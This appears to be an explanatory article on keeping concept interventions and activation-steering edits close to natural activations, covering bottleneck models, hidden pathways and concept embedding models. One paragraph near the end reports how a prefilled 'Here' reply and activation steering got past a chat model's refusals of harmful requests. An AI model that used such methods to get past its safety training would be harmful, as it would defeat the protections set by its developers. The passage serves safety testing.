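# Keeping concept interventions in-distribution with learned embeddings and generative priors

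## What a concept intervention changes inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation, and passes that list on until the network produces an answer. In a network trained to name birds, some of these numbers carry information about attributes that a person could also see in the photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. Researchers call such attributes concepts. A concept intervention sets a concept to a chosen value inside the network at test time and lets the remaining layers recompute the answer. People intervene to correct a mistake, to find out what the answer would have been if the wing had been brown, or to steer a language model toward a certain way of writing.

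In each case, researchers assume that the later layers will respond sensibly to an altered activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers rely on this assumption everywhere and often leave it untested. Some experiments multiply an internal feature by as much as fifteen. This might produce a state that no ordinary input would, and the network's response is then hard to predict.

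### Concept bottleneck models

Interventions are simplest in a network built for them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revisits an older design that splits the network in two. An encoder g maps the input x to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f maps those scores to the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the answer depends on the input only through the scores. Training requires inputs labeled with both the correct answer and the true concept values, but at test time the model predicts the concepts from the input alone.

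The main image task uses CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The label predictor is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest sum.

Suppose glare on the feathers leads g to give "black wing" a low score, but a birder can see that the wing is black. The scores are logits, unbounded numbers that a further function would turn into probabilities, so the birder cannot just enter a 1. Koh and colleagues set the black-wing logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training set, and the logits of the wing colours that the bird lacks to their 5th percentile. They edit all the wing colours together because identifying the right one settles the rest. Every other score stays as g produced it. The label predictor then recomputes its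 output and may predict a different species. The same operation can be used to answer what-if questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which changing a black bird with a black beak from medium-sized to large, with everything else held constant, can change the answer from crow to raven.

These corrections can help a lot. In a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the bird task, a large gain required correcting several concept groups.

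Even here, an edit can give f an input unlike those it was trained on. Koh and colleagues trained some label predictors on the true concept values and others on the encoder's predictions, which have a different distribution. On the X-rays, the predictor trained on true values did slightly worse without interventions but best with all ten concepts corrected. In one model whose training put little weight on the concepts, replacing predicted values with true ones slightly raised the error. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the percentile rule for the birds is makeshift. It keeps each logit within its usual range, but a bottleneck with dozens of logits at their extremes may still be a kind of vector that was rare in f's training.

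A concept intervention changes the model's estimate, not the thing being estimated. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score can then make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not improve the arthritis.

Intervention gains on CUB, the bird dataset, are weaker evidence than they look, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, giving all birds of a species the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared those labels with the original image-by-image annotations and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from errors by the single annotator who labelled each image, and some from attributes that the photograph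 does not show. A model can therefore score well on "curved beak" by recognising the species from other cues, and its label predictor then learns to treat the score as evidence of species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak is instead reporting the beak's shape. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so how much harm this mismatch does remains open.

### Editing a network that has no bottleneck

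Most networks have no layer of labelled scores. A partial substitute is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on a standard network got about 9% of concept values wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. More fundamentally, they noted that knowing which combination of neurons predicts a concept is not enough to determine how to alter the activation so that only that concept changes.

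Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the probe into an editing tool. They cut the trained network at some layer and write z for the activation there. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a probe q on a small labelled set, so that q(z) predicts the concepts.
2. For the input at hand and the wanted concept values c′, find a new activation z′ that minimises λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).
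3. Run the rest of the network on z′ and take the new answer.

Here L is the concept loss, which is small when the probe reads the wanted values from z′, and d is a distance, Euclidean by default. The number λ sets their relative weight. With a linear probe and a single concept, the edit moves z along the probe's weight vector, because that is the shortest way to change the reading. Both terms of the objective depend only on the probe and the starting point z, so the objective contains no information about where the network's other activations lie.

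On synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues plotted original and edited activations along their two main axes of variation. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations stayed mostly among the originals, but at 0.4 many lay outside. Yet interventions became more effective as λ increased, up to 3.2, and the main experiments used 0.8. The edits that improved accuracy in those experiments therefore probably also lay outside the range of the original activations, so leaving that range does not by itself stop an edit from working. On chest X-rays, interventions did not improve the original networks' predictions at all, and Laguna and colleagues suspect that those networks may not rely strongly on the labelled findings. If so, making z′ more like the original activations would not have helped.

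The usual edit for language models, steering, is cruder. It adds a fixed vector to the activation, giving h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction of the concept and α the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs to reduce the noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended in the answer letter that displays a behaviour and the other in the letter for its opposite. They subtracted the second prompt's activation at the answer letter from the first's, averaged the differences to get v, and added αv at every position after the user's prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still uses this form, with random vectors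 of equal length as a control.

The effect can be large. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, the average probability of the answer that displayed hallucination (making things up) rose from 0.54 to 0.78 with α = 1 and fell to 0.42 with α = −1. But the sycophancy vector, meant to make the model flatter its user, slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that effectiveness varies substantially across concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers.

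Stronger steering also degrades the text, which is why Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of α. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to take effect. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it about 40% longer. One of their steered outputs, meant to be about scientific testing, got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

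Steering can also fail for other reasons. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 datasets of behaviours and found steering less reliable where the individual differences behind v pointed in different directions. A single straight direction may approximate some behaviours poorly, in which case the edit misses its target whether or not the edited state looks natural.

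### What counts as in-distribution

An internal state is in-distribution if it lies in a region where the network's states fall reasonably often on ordinary inputs. Even a small language model's activations may have 2,048 coordinates, but the activations produced by ordinary inputs are spread unevenly through that space. Researchers picture them as concentrated in a thin, curved region called the activation manifold, and call an edited state off-manifold when it falls outside that region.

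The definition has to use frequency and nearness, because requiring exact reachability would rule out too much. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under mild assumptions that, with probability one, no prompt reproduces a steered state. There are only countably many prompts, and therefore countably many states they can produce, so a shifted state will almost never match one exactly. This holds for random vectors and for differences of means. Even a vector constructed to match a natural state at one position leads to a mismatch at the next. The theorem is relevant to inferring from steering what a user could achieve by prompting, but it cannot distinguish a mild edit from a damaging one, since both miss every reachable state. The effect on later layers depends on how far the edited state is from common states.

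An intervention can easily push an activation outside the natural distribution, even when it combines values that each occur naturally. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common ways of editing or reconstructing activations in real networks, including a shift along a difference of means. All three produced activations that were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

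Steering activations in a straight line can also distort a model's predictions when the activations lie in a curved region. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), one group of a language model's final activations produces predictions in a bell curve around 300, and another group produces a bell curve around 700, both with a spread of 100. Adding the difference between the group means moves the activations along a straight line. By the time the predictions centre on 500, they are spread far more widely than in a natural bell curve. A path that follows the curved region also moves the centre to 500 but keeps the spread close to 100.

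The later layers can misbehave on other activations because training only adjusts them to reduce the average error on the training inputs, and that error depends only on their output at the activations those inputs produce. Two versions of f that agree on all these activations have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) recounts an experiment that exploited this freedom at a network's inputs. Slack and colleagues trained a model to differ from an original only away from the natural data, which let them manipulate explanations that depend on unnatural, spliced-together inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes a model in such regions as "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved". The same argument applies to internal states, because the later layers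 are themselves a network whose inputs are activations.

Still, f won't necessarily fail off the manifold. Networks are mostly smooth functions, so a small step outside will often give a sensible answer, as the probe edits at λ = 0.8 suggest. But neither the training error nor high accuracy on ordinary inputs guarantees this.

### Unnatural edits and unusual inputs

A state can also be off-distribution before anyone edits it, if the input is unlike the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Without any intervention, a standard network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the best bottleneck models 48%.

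Discussions of interventions often conflate this problem with the one in which an edit makes an ordinary input's state unnatural. When the input is already unusual, an edit can make its state more natural. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, studied corrections on noisy bird photographs. In a bottleneck with a single score per concept, each correction replaces a score with a fixed constant, which brings the state closer to those seen in training. In models that represent each concept by a longer vector computed from the image, traces of the noise remained in the bottleneck even after every concept was corrected.

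A first check is therefore whether the activation was close to natural activations before the edit. If it was, and the edited activation is not, the edit caused the problem and changing it can fix it. If the activation was already far from natural ones, a more careful edit will not be enough, because the problem also affects parts of the state that the user did not intend to change.

The choice of remedy depends mostly on whether the model can still be trained. If it can, training can include interventions, so that f is trained on edited states before deployment, or it can give each concept a pair of learned embeddings to switch between. Another option is fine-tuning for intervenability, which made the chest X-ray networks of Laguna and colleagues respond to corrections that previously had no effect. If the model is frozen, only the edit can be adjusted. For example, a generative prior, which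 models natural activations, can be used to move z′ back toward them before the later layers run.

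## Deciding whether an unnatural edited state matters

Repairing an edit takes work and can weaken its effect, so the first step is to decide whether it needs repair. The edited state's distance from natural states is an unreliable guide. Most common edits would fail a strict limit on that distance, but many of them do no harm, and some harmful edits lie closer to natural states than harmless ones do.

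### How edits leave the natural region

Grant and colleagues prove that most other shapes have the same problem as the disc in the previous section, where exchanging one coordinate gave a point r√2 from the centre. Exchanging coordinates between points in a region always gives points inside that region only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take.

If exchanging single coordinates between natural states never leaves the natural region, then the region contains every combination of the values that each coordinate takes in natural states. We can reach any such combination by starting from a natural state that has one of the wanted values and copying in the others, one at a time, from natural states that have them. Each exchange stays inside the region, so the end result does too. The only convex regions (those without dents or holes) with this property are boxes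 with sides parallel to the axes. Exchanging single coordinates is therefore safe only when they vary independently, and concepts usually don't; for example, few birds have both a duck's bill and a woodpecker's feet.

The proof guarantees that some exchange leaves the region, but not that a typical one does, or by how much. Grant and colleagues therefore took measurements on language models with seven or eight billion parameters, using three methods:

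- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups, much as steering does.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a change of coordinates after which a concept occupies only a few of them. It then copies those coordinates from one input's activation into another's. The network stays frozen while DAS learns the coordinates that best produce the answer the new concept value calls for.

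Mean-difference patching, the sparse autoencoder and DAS all left a gap between edited and natural activations. Grant and colleagues measured it with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form another. The sparse autoencoder's gap is purely reconstruction error, because nobody had changed a feature. Mean-difference patching and DAS are known for producing the intended behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues do not conclude from the distances that any of the three methods is invalid.

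### Changes that the following computation ignores

Some divergence cannot affect the output. Suppose the next layer only adds two coordinates. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may produce a state that no input would, but the sum stays the same. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 leaves its output unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the computation after the edit, written ψ. A change v is behaviourally null when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x of interest.

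Divergence can also be harmless when the later layers use only coarse information about a coordinate. For example, they might use only the sign of coordinate b, where b tends to be large when another coordinate, a, is large. Copying a small positive b into a state with a large a would create a pair of values that never occur together, but the output would not change because b would still be positive.

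Grant and colleagues turn this into a practical test. They fit a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the edited one and call the part of the edited state that lies outside this surface v. They then add v to many natural states, and if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, they treat v as harmless. This result applies only to the states tested and to the output as a whole. The two changes of 5 would still mislead someone studying what a single weight contributes, because each alters its own term of the sum.

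### The right answer through the wrong unit

Divergence is pernicious, in the terms of Grant and colleagues, when it activates a hidden pathway: a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Their example is a circuit in which four inputs, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

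ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The circuit adds the three units and outputs class A if the total is above zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural examples. The A examples average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the B examples average (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The edit that should turn B into A therefore adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Inputs h₁ to h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
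|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits flip the decision to A. In case 2 the flip comes through u₁, which also fires on a natural A example. In case 1 it comes entirely through u₃, which doesn't fire on any of the four natural examples. Since u₃ plays no part in recognising natural A examples, the difference vector in case 1 doesn't capture how the circuit recognises class A. A researcher who looked only at the decisions would count two successes and might conclude that it does.

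Distance does not distinguish the two cases, because each edited state lies about 0.87 from the nearest natural example and exactly 0.5 from the line segment joining the two A examples.

Projection does not distinguish the two cases either. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the case 1 state to the nearest point on that segment switches u₃ off and undoes the flip, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the same projection also undoes the flip in case 2. Both states land on the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the only point on the segment that the circuit does not assign to A. An edit can therefore lose its effect after projection either because it relied on a hidden pathway or because the projected state happened to land on a point that the circuit treats differently from the rest of the segment.

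An edit can mislead even without a silent unit. Suppose a layer computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so they cancel. Copying h₂ = 3 from the natural state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the result from 1 to −1, which is also the first state's result. The edit seems to show that h₂ determines the result, but on natural inputs only h₃ and h₄ do. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

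### Changes that appear only in another context

An edit can pass every test in one setting and fail in the next. To show how, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the circuit, along with a signal c that represents the context. The highest of three scores now decides, and ties go to A:

- A scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B scores 0.25
- C scores u₃ + c − 1

For the edited state of case 1, where u₃ = 0.5, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The circuit outputs A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On the natural examples u₃ is zero, so the circuit cannot output C until c passes 1.25. At c = 1, all four natural examples therefore keep their correct class, while the edited state is classified as C. Testing the edit only at c = 0 would not have revealed this change, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They recommend testing edits in varied contexts,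 since nobody can check every one, and reporting any divergence that is not behaviourally null.

Some evidence suggests that distance predicts this sort of trouble. In a synthetic classification task, Grant and colleagues learned DAS coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the second group was lower when edited states were farther from natural ones in training, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. However, some runs used the counterfactual latent loss, a training term that pulls edited states toward natural ones, and this loss may have improved accuracy for reasons other than the shorter distance.

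### Looking for hidden pathways in real networks

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an earlier case. When an edit copies one direction of an activation, that direction can combine two parts. The first varies from input to input but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but hardly ever varies. Copying along the combined direction lets the first part's variation drive the second, so the network gives the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant.

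They suggest two checks. The first is to remove the disconnected part and repeat the edit. If the effect stays about the same, the dormant pathway is probably not responsible. The second is to compare how widely natural examples spread along each part.

Researchers dispute how much this matters. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that well-supported cases could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" (quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026).

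In an ordinary network, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason, so a detector can't be scored against known answers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to seven billion parameters. The planted units were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark and fired only when an edit pushed the later layers beyond their usual range. Switching the units off and rerunning the edit showed whether its success depended on them.

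Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance did worse than guessing on a task about choosing "he" or "she", where the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a locally fitted surface scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than edits that succeeded properly. Liu and Chen suspect that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine change often takes a larger one. The practical test of Grant and colleagues, which adds the leftover part v to other states, ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

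A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron over natural runs that ended in the same answer. They then reran the edited network with every neuron held within its range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher whenever the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. It mostly failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. First projecting the later activations onto a locally fitted surface helped on some models and tasks, but on one model-task pair no detector reliably beat guessing.

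Liu and Chen also applied the range test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons, whether the edits were made by mean-difference patching, ordinary DAS or copying whole activations. This suggests that successful edits rarely depend on the kind of failure in the toy circuit, where a single unit leaves its natural range. It doesn't rule out unusual combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of those Liu and Chen had planted.

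The exception was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the concept. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the restricted form's successes on matching verbs to subjects relied on out-of-range neurons.

Learned edits deserve more suspicion than averaged ones, because training rewards any edit that produces the answer. When the easily detected pathways were planted, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task ran mostly through them. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a related problem without planting any pathways. They compared learned edits with copying the entire activation from another input, which involves no learning and shows what the network itself passes on at that point.

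In a small model given film reviews, copying only the part of the activation along one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation just before the output. This is possible because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up, so a part that contributes +3 and a remainder that contributes −2 make a whole of +1. The copied part is never longer than the whole difference between the two activations, so checking the edit's size would not detect the problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole copy instead of maximising the answer, most of the excess disappeared.

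### Steered states that no prompt produces

The previous section mentioned the theorem of Mishra and colleagues that, almost surely, no prompt produces a steered state exactly. Write F for the network up to the layer in question, Θ for its parameters, and sᵢ for the word piece at position i. A steered state depends on the steered states before it as well as on the added vector:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; Θ) + λv,

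where v is the steering vector and λ its strength. The proof runs as follows:

1. Fix two prompts, steer the first, and let g(Θ) be the squared distance between a steered state of the first and a natural state of the second.
2. If the network uses smooth activation functions, g is analytic in Θ, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero.
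3. Exhibit one setting of the parameters where g is above zero. This rules out the first possibility.
4. There are only countably many pairs of prompts and positions, so the chance that any of them produces a match is still zero.

The probability is over the random initial parameters, and an earlier result lets Mishra and colleagues extend the claim to models trained for a finite number of steps. For difference-of-means vectors, they also assume that the example prompts differ in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. As worded, the second assumption fails for chat models whose prompts all start with the same token, though a weaker assumption appears to be enough for the proof.

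The result depends on prompts being discrete. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the standard building blocks of language models can reach every output if their inputs can be any vectors. Such a block computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales x to a roughly fixed length, so f(LN(x)) is bounded by some M. To reach a target y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps the ball of radius M around y into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in that ball solves the equation. A steered state therefore has an exact source among arbitrary input vectors, but not among those that correspond to text.

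The theorem of Mishra and colleagues does not distinguish mild edits from damaging ones, because an activation can lack an exact source, meaning a prompt that produces it, without being rare. Changing one coordinate of a natural activation by a billionth almost certainly gives a state that no prompt produces, but that state still lies among the natural ones, and the later layers will respond almost exactly as before. Conversely, a long string of random characters is a prompt, so its activations have an exact source however unusual they are.

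A repaired state probably still won't match one that an input produces exactly. Inputs can produce only a countable set of states, and a generative prior with a smooth density spreads its probability over a continuum, so a state drawn from it will almost surely fall outside that set. Projection onto a fitted surface may miss the set too, but it can move the state into a well-populated region. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. Their theorem doesn't cover models that round their numbers coarsely, where exact matches become possible, although a search on one such model found none.

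Their experiments provide a little evidence about how close steered states are to natural ones. For each position, they tried every word piece in the vocabulary and looked for a matching activation. This recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first position on steered activations, in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The nearest match was usually the original word piece, even under strong steering, so the edit had not moved the state close to that of another prompt of the same length.

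### Harm depends on what the edit is for

The edit that turns a B into an A through u₃ works well enough for someone who only needs the circuit to answer A and will use it only where c stays below 0.75. If c can reach 1 in use, the edit can fail. The edit is misleading in every context as evidence of how the circuit recognises A.

Grant and colleagues conclude that no complete list of harmless changes can exist, because whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. Liu and Chen likewise limit their detector to claims about a network's natural mechanism. They accept that out-of-range activity may be fine when the claim is that a direction is enough to control behaviour.

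The purpose of the edit determines which evidence counts, so it has to be settled first. A doctor who corrects a finding on an X-ray needs the new diagnosis to be more accurate, including for patients with unusual combinations of findings. Whether the bottleneck vector was common in training matters only if it affects that accuracy. A researcher who claims that a network uses a concept at some layer needs more evidence than a changed answer. They should also compare the edit with copying the whole activation and check the neurons in later layers.

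A safety tester needs to know whether an attacker can edit activations or only type prompts. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a trick that makes the model begin its reply with "Here". On one version of Llama 3, a 2024 chat model, the trick raised the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. On a version with extra safety training, the trick never worked, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time. The second result is a serious warning if attackers can download the model, but it does not show that anyone could get the same behaviour by typing.

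## Swapping in learned embeddings for a concept

When a bottleneck model stores each concept as one number, a user who corrects a concept has to decide which number to enter. Concept embedding models (CEMs) use a vector instead and compute the replacement vector from the photograph, so the label predictor usually receives an input close to those it was trained on. But the concept's vector can carry information about the answer, and researchers disagree about whether this helps users or misleads them.

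### Choosing a number to enter

To intervene on a concept, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of its training logits for "true" and the 5th for "false". In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain that such a rule is needed because the model learns to predict a concept's value from its representation but doesn't define a distribution over representations given a value. The two percentiles substitute for that distribution.

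Percentiles are a crude substitute. Suppose only 3% of the training birds have a certain concept, and the encoder gives all of them higher logits than the other birds. The 95th percentile is then still the logit of a bird without the concept, so correcting the concept to "true" sets its logit too low. The percentile is also the same for every photograph, so replacing the original logit with it erases any other information that logit carried.

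Koh and colleagues also trained a model whose label predictor takes probabilities as input, so that a user can enter 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this model, but before any correction its error rate on bird species was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the model with logits. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares these rules with two others. One enters a probability of 0.05 or 0.95 instead of 0 or 1. The other, called the confidence-region strategy, needs a model that predicts a joint distribution over all the concept logits. It makes the corrected values as probable as possible while keeping the logits within a region that is plausible under the distribution predicted for that input. Entering 0 or 1 usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on the final answer.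 The confidence-region strategy, which stays closest to the model's predictions, was often better for concept accuracy.

### Two embeddings for every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each concept two vectors, or embeddings: c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for it being absent. For a given photograph, the model works as follows:

1. A network turns the photograph into a short list of numbers, h.
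2. For each concept, two small layers compute c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺) and c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻). The function a leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones.
3. A scoring function reads both embeddings and computes the probability that the concept is present, p = σ(W[c⁺, c⁻] + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All concepts share the same W and b.
4. The model mixes the two embeddings in proportion to that probability: ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.
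5. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a linear layer predicts the answer from the result.

Training adjusts all of these parts together to minimise L_task + α · L_concept, where L_task penalises wrong answers, L_concept penalises wrong concept probabilities, and α sets the balance between them.

To correct a concept, the user sets p to 1 or 0. Suppose that for "black wing" the model computes c⁺ = (1.0, 0.2), c⁻ = (−0.6, 0.8) and p = 0.1. The label predictor then receives

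0.1 · (1.0, 0.2) + 0.9 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.44, 0.74).

If a birder sees that the wing is black and sets p to 1, the vector becomes (1.0, 0.2). The birder's value replaces the scoring function's output, which would still be 0.1 because the embeddings don't change. In general, correcting a concept to "present" moves the vector by (1 − p)(c⁺ − c⁻), where p is the model's original value, so the edit is large when p was near 0 and tiny when it was near 1.

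Unlike a percentile, c⁺ differs from photograph to photograph. The birder supplies one bit of information, and the model computes the rest of the vector from the image.

### Why the replacement is usually familiar

The concept loss pushes p toward 1 when a concept is present and toward 0 when it is absent. If p is close to 0 or 1 for most concepts, most of the mixed vectors lie close to c⁺ or c⁻. With the embeddings above and p = 0.97, for example, the mixture is (0.95, 0.22), only 0.05 away from c⁺. The label predictor therefore trains mostly on vectors near c⁺ or c⁻, and a correction replaces the mixed vector with one of these two embeddings.

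This argument has a weakness, because c⁺ depends on the photograph. In ordinary training, the label predictor receives c⁺ at nearly full weight only when the model finds the concept present. When p = 0.1, c⁺ makes up a tenth of the mixture, and its gradient from the task loss is also scaled by 0.1. The pair of embeddings must also differ between a photograph with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.97, since the scoring function computes p from the pair alone. The c⁺ used in a correction may therefore lie some distance from the c⁺ vectors that the label predictor learned to use.

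The architecture alone does not seem to be enough. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that CEMs trained without RandInt, the method of random training-time corrections described in the next section, gained very little from corrections, even with all 112 bird concepts labelled. This could be because c⁺ is unfamiliar to the label predictor, or because the predictor relies mostly on other information in the vectors.

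A p close to 0 or 1 also doesn't mean the model is right. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the concepts are present. On synthetic data it was about 24 percentage points for a CEM, against 14 for the best model they tested. A user can rely on p to calculate how far a correction will move the vector, but not necessarily to decide which concepts need correcting.

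### Familiar vectors in an unfamiliar combination

The label predictor reads all the concept vectors together, so their combination can be out of distribution even when each vector is in distribution. For example, two concepts might always be both present or both absent in the training photographs. If a linear label predictor computes the score for "duck" by adding a weight for each concept that is present, weights of 1 and 1 give a score of 0 when both concepts are absent and 2 when both are present. Weights of 3 and −1 give the same scores, so both pairs of weights fit the training photographs equally well.

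Now the model misses both concepts in a photograph of a duck, and the user corrects only the second. With weights of 1 and 1, the duck score rises from 0 to 1. With weights of 3 and −1, it falls to −1, even though the user entered a true value. Correcting the first concept as well brings the score to 2 in either case. Common training methods that penalise large weights make equal weights more likely but don't guarantee them.

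The range of natural combinations can be narrow. In the bird experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the bottleneck had 112 vectors of 16 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers in all, but the model computed all of them from an h of only 16 numbers. The bottleneck vectors that photographs can produce therefore lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions, and overriding even one p will almost always move the bottleneck off that surface. The earlier examples showed that such divergence can be harmless, but using a familiar vector for each concept does little to guarantee that the combination is familiar.

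Setting all the wing colours at once, as Koh and colleagues did, prevents a bird from having wings that are both entirely white and entirely brown. But it does not account for links between different groups of concepts, such as beak shape and feet.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while a user works through a list of corrections. They used hybrid bottlenecks, which combine concept scores with extra unlabeled numbers. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss on the species was higher at any point than before the first correction.

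One group of models had trained on states in which every concept was correct. Correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved their answers on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a harmful state. An extra penalty for corrections that raise the loss cut this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, and the worst rise in loss averaged 0.0054 without the extra penalty.

Verghese and colleagues attribute the problem to concept combinations unlike those in training. They point out that correcting one concept but not the concepts correlated with it can produce such a combination even when the concept set is complete. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because the concept sets were incomplete and they didn't measure how far the edited states were from natural ones. They also didn't test CEMs, so the percentages may not apply to them. Still, the duck example would work the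 same way with embeddings in place of single numbers.

One possible remedy is to let a correction to one concept also shift the predictions for related concepts. The stochastic models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues do this by learning how concepts vary together.

### Results on birds and faces

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested CEMs on the 112 bird concepts and on a task with far too few concepts. The second task used about 16,900 face photographs from the CelebA dataset and eight yes-or-no attributes, chosen to be as evenly split as possible. Each of the 256 combinations of attributes was a class, but the models received labels for only six of the attributes. A model that predicted those six perfectly but had no other information could only narrow the answer to four classes, so it would be right about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the other two attributes were unevenly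 split or predictable from the six.

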